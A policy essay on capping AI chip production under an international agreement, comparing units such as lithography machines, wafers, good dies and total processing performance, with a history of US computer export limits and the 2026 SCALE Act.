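In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest that inspectors could use floor area or the number of lithography machines to put an upper bound on a plant's chip output. This is a sensible use of the count, but the bound is loose. Ten EUV machines running nonstop at 220 wafers per hour could make 19.3 million passes a year, enough for about 960,000 wafers at 20 passes each. At the speeds machines actually average, they would finish closer to 300,000. Inspectors who found the plant shipping a million wafers a year would know it had undeclared machines, but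 a plant making 300,000 could secretly triple its output without exceeding the bound.

Weighting machines by speed is an easy way to fix part of this problem. Under a cap of 1,600 wafers per hour in combined rated speed, an owner could have ten NXE:3600Ds rated at 160 each, or seven NXE:3800Es rated at 220 each, for a total of 1,540. Upgrading those seven to 230 would bring the total to 1,610, just over the limit. Weighting also matters for immersion machines. AEI gives speeds of 275 to 330 wafers per hour for the class that makes up most of China's recent purchases, so two fleets with the same number of machines could differ in combined speed by 20%. Inspectors would need speed ratings measured at the same light dose, and ASML's records of upgrades.

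Exposure passes are probably the worst of the six units. Inspectors would need access to machine logs, which reveal a lot about how a plant makes its chips, and the limit would still miss any reduction in passes per wafer. Wafer starts account for that reduction and are easier to check, since inspectors can compare the blank wafers a plant receives with the finished and scrapped wafers that leave. Logs would be more useful for catching false declarations. If a plant's machines made far more passes than its declared wafers needed, inspectors could ask the plant to explain the difference.

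A plant could evade a limit on good dies by reporting working dies as scrap and sending them to an unregistered packaging company. Under the draft treaty, a broken finished chip counts as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction. Applying the same rule to dies would prevent this evasion, but inspectors would learn the plant's yields.

Finished chips reveal less about the plant. To add up different models, the treaty uses total processing performance, a measure from US export rules that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 does 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores 989 × 16, or 15,824. Rubin would score about 80,000 on Patel's round figure, so shipping one would use as much of a plant's allowance as shipping about five H100s. The limit would therefore not need revising when Nvidia released a faster chip.

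Counting products without studying the factory has a Cold War precedent. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let inspectors monitor the exits of former missile plants for thirteen years, weighing and sometimes x-raying any vehicle big enough to carry a banned missile. Chips are much harder to check this way because a standard carrier of 25 wafers can hold up to 2,000 large AI dies, and nobody can judge a chip's speed from the outside. Inspectors would have to seal shipments and test samples. Wasil and colleagues suggest also taking samples partway through production.

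It helps that fewer than 20 plants make leading AI chips, according to Scher and Thiergart (2024) in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They propose following each chip from the plant to a declared data centre, with a registry of owners and locations, random checks that the listed chips are present, and cameras if visits are too infrequent to catch smuggling. They think this could begin with existing technology, whereas secure chips that report their own location were at least two years away when they wrote.

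Researchers have paid less attention to inspecting chip plants than to tracking chip production. Of the eight proposals that *How to Catch a GPU* compares, six would track chip production, three would inspect chip plants and two would cap production. Both proposals that would cap production would also track the chips, but neither would inspect the plants. The comparison has no category for a cap on chipmaking machines.

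At a mature plant, the choice of unit has a modest effect on how often the parties have to meet. If chip designs and processes keep improving at Nvidia's pace, a 25% tolerance lasts six months when the cap counts machines and just under eight when it counts wafers or good dies. Inspectors would need far more access to gain those almost two months. Counting good dies would help much more at a new plant with poor yields. Only a limit on total performance would cover the largest source of growth, which is the rising performance of each die.

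A limit on total performance restricts what a plant ships but not what it could ship, so a plant with twice the capacity it needs could double its output soon after its government left the agreement. The parties could keep a loose cap on machines to prevent that. If they tolerated a 100% excess in potential wafer output, and only throughput grew, they could leave the machine cap unchanged for nearly seven years.

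### How the United States revised its computer limits

Governments have revised technical limits on fast-moving technology before. In the 1990s, American companies needed a licence to sell computers above a certain speed to countries such as China, India and Russia. Officials measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The table shows the speed above which sales to military buyers in these countries required a licence or advance notice.

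| Date of policy or announcement | Limit (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit was 1,500 before 1996, according to testimony published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. Civilian buyers had a higher limit than military buyers until late 2000, when the Federal Register notice *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) announced a single limit for both. The limit for military buyers doubled about every 11 months between 1996 and 2002.

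Officials kept raising the limit because ordinary computers kept reaching it. The Arms Control Association reported that a desktop with Intel's Pentium III ran at about 1,300 MTOPS in 1999, and that Intel expected to sell chips capable of more than 5,000 the next year. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) reports that most new desktops ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS by 2004. By then, the 1996 limit would have covered almost any new office PC.

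Congress had slowed revision by writing the figure of 2,000 into a 1997 law, reproduced in the U.S. Code. To raise the level for advance notice, the president had to report to Congress and then wait about 180 days in 1999 and 2000. By early 2001 the wait was 60 days, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. The Bureau of Export Administration noted that the government had promised in July 1999 to review its policy every six months. The Arms Control Association reported that officials had postponed the 1999 increase to avoid partisan attacks.

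Frequent reviews were not always careful. The increase to 190,000 began with a letter from an industry group, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), a report by Congress's auditors. Industry representatives told officials that servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors would become widely available in early 2002. The auditors contacted the ten companies named in the president's report and found that only one was making such a server by May and that some had no plans to. The Department of Commerce had not done a formal study of foreign availability, because industry had already made its case informally.

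International agreement took longer. The United States raised its limit in January 2002 without consensus from the Wassenaar Arrangement, the group of then 33 countries through which it coordinates these controls. The group revised its list that December, and the US government took another year to adopt the resulting increase from 28,000 to 190,000 in its general controls, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003).

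By then officials and companies agreed that MTOPS no longer measured modern computers well. After a two-year review, the government replaced it in 2006 with adjusted peak performance, measured in weighted trillions of operations per second. The new formula gives more weight to vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once. The government set the new limit at 0.75, but GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that officials had not documented why they chose that number. Of the 29 computers the government had licensed for export under extensive conditions since 2002, 28 no longer needed a licence under the new limit.

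The government had therefore relaxed the limit considerably while changing the unit. If parties to a machine cap want to switch to wafers or total performance, they should convert the existing limit into the new unit before arguing about whether to make it stricter. Otherwise nobody will be able to tell how much of the change is a concession.

Wassenaar members later raised the adjusted peak performance limit several times. They agreed on one increase in December 2009, but the president did not report it to Congress until February 2011, according to BIS. Another increase, agreed in December 2015, entered US rules nine months later, according to the Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016). Total processing performance is a newer unit for individual AI chips.

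A machine cap would be harder to revise than the computer limits were. Manufacturers wanted the computer limits to rise, as they had to when technology improved, but the owners of chipmaking machines would lobby to delay the reductions that a machine cap needs.

### A limit that moves every year

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, wants a yearly calculation to set the limit on AI chip exports. His first version was a letter asking the Commerce Secretary to tie the limit to the best chip China could make in commercially relevant numbers (House Select Committee on China, 2025). His bill, the *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), or SCALE Act, followed in April 2026. It had no co-sponsors and had not advanced by June, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports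 (SCALE) Act of 2026* (2026).

Under the bill, officials would identify each year the most capable AI chip that an adversary had designed and made in China. To count, the chip would have to be made in large enough numbers to meet at least 25% of all adversaries' demand. American companies could then apply to sell chips with up to 110% of its performance. If no chip met the 25% test, officials would refuse every application. They would also normally refuse a sale that took adversaries' total AI hardware above 5% of the amount in the United States, half the share that Moolenaar had proposed in his letter.

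Officials could easily raise the limit on chip performance, but they could lower it only by telling Congress in writing that a specific security threat required it. This could matter because Huawei's newer Ascend 950 is weaker than its 910C. If a 910C made entirely in China (about 0.8 H100s) had passed the 25% test one year, the limit would have been 0.88 H100s. If only the 950 (about 0.5) passed the next year, the calculation would give 0.55, but the limit would normally stay at 0.88. The same rule would not work for a cap on machines, because the number of machines allowed has to fall as output per machine rises.

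The bill places more restrictions on changing the unit than on changing the number. Officials would have to keep the original metrics for two years after their first assessment. After that, they would need to give Congress 90 days' notice of any change, and either of two committees could block them from altering or dropping a metric. This should prevent a repeat of 2006, though two years is a long time to keep a bad metric when AI chips are changing quickly.

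AEI proposes fixed thresholds for lithography machines, based on wavelength, overlay accuracy, aperture and immersion. It wants them to cover machines like one that was designed for 28 nm chips but that SMIC has been testing for 7 nm production. Such thresholds are a good way to decide which machines a cap should count, and they need revision only when plants find new uses for machines below them. But none of the four properties measures speed, so the installed machines could get much faster without any of them crossing a threshold.

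### Formula or negotiation

The simplest automatic rule for a machine cap is to reset it each year to the agreed output divided by the measured output per machine. Under this rule, the hypothetical plant's limit would fall from ten machines to five by year 4. If the regulator uses last year's measurements, output will always exceed the target by about a year's growth. That excess is tolerable for wafers, at 10.7%, but not for computing, at 56%, so the formula should include a forecast of the coming year's growth.

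Owners could then plan several years ahead. House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Introduces SCALE Act To Create Objective Chip Export Standards* (2026), which presents Moolenaar's similar case for his bill, calls the system "predictable" and "enforceable". But a formula that relies on estimates isn't fully objective. The SCALE Act requires an estimate of China's total demand for AI chips, and a modest change in that estimate could decide whether a chip passes the 25% test. Under a machine cap, the parties would argue similarly about effective throughput.

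Negotiators can consider things that a formula leaves out, such as whether a memory shortage is about to end, but they can also stall. The draft treaty's council would begin with only the United States and China, and would need consensus to make any change. If they failed to agree, the old cap on machines would stay in force while output per machine kept growing, so the country whose plants were improving fastest would gain from deadlock. The parties could remove that advantage by agreeing in advance that the cap falls by a set percentage each year unless they all vote to stop it.

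Formulas give owners a stronger reason to hide improvements. A plant that reports a 25% gain in output per machine loses a fifth of its machines, so its managers have reason to delay upgrades until after the yearly measurement and to idle machines during it. The SCALE Act creates the opposite incentive, because both Nvidia and a Chinese company that wants to buy its chips would want American officials to overestimate Chinese chips.

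The parties could let owners keep part of each gain. If the formula cancelled four-fifths of the growth in throughput, measured on a logarithmic scale, wafer output from a capped fleet would rise by about 2% a year instead of 10.7%, and a 25% tolerance would last 11 years. Owners would lose less by reporting honestly, though an owner who cheated undetected would still gain more than an honest one. Regulators should therefore base the formula as far as possible on outside records, such as ASML's upgrade sales and the wafer suppliers' deliveries.

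The best arrangement is probably a cap that falls on a fixed schedule, with negotiations only after one of the sudden jumps. The schedule would not depend on what any plant reports, so owners could improve their machines without having to give up more of them. It doesn't need to be very accurate. If the schedule assumed that wafer output per machine would grow by 10% a year and the true rate was 12%, total output would take about 12 years to drift 25% above the target. But if the true rate was 20%, it would take about two and a half years.
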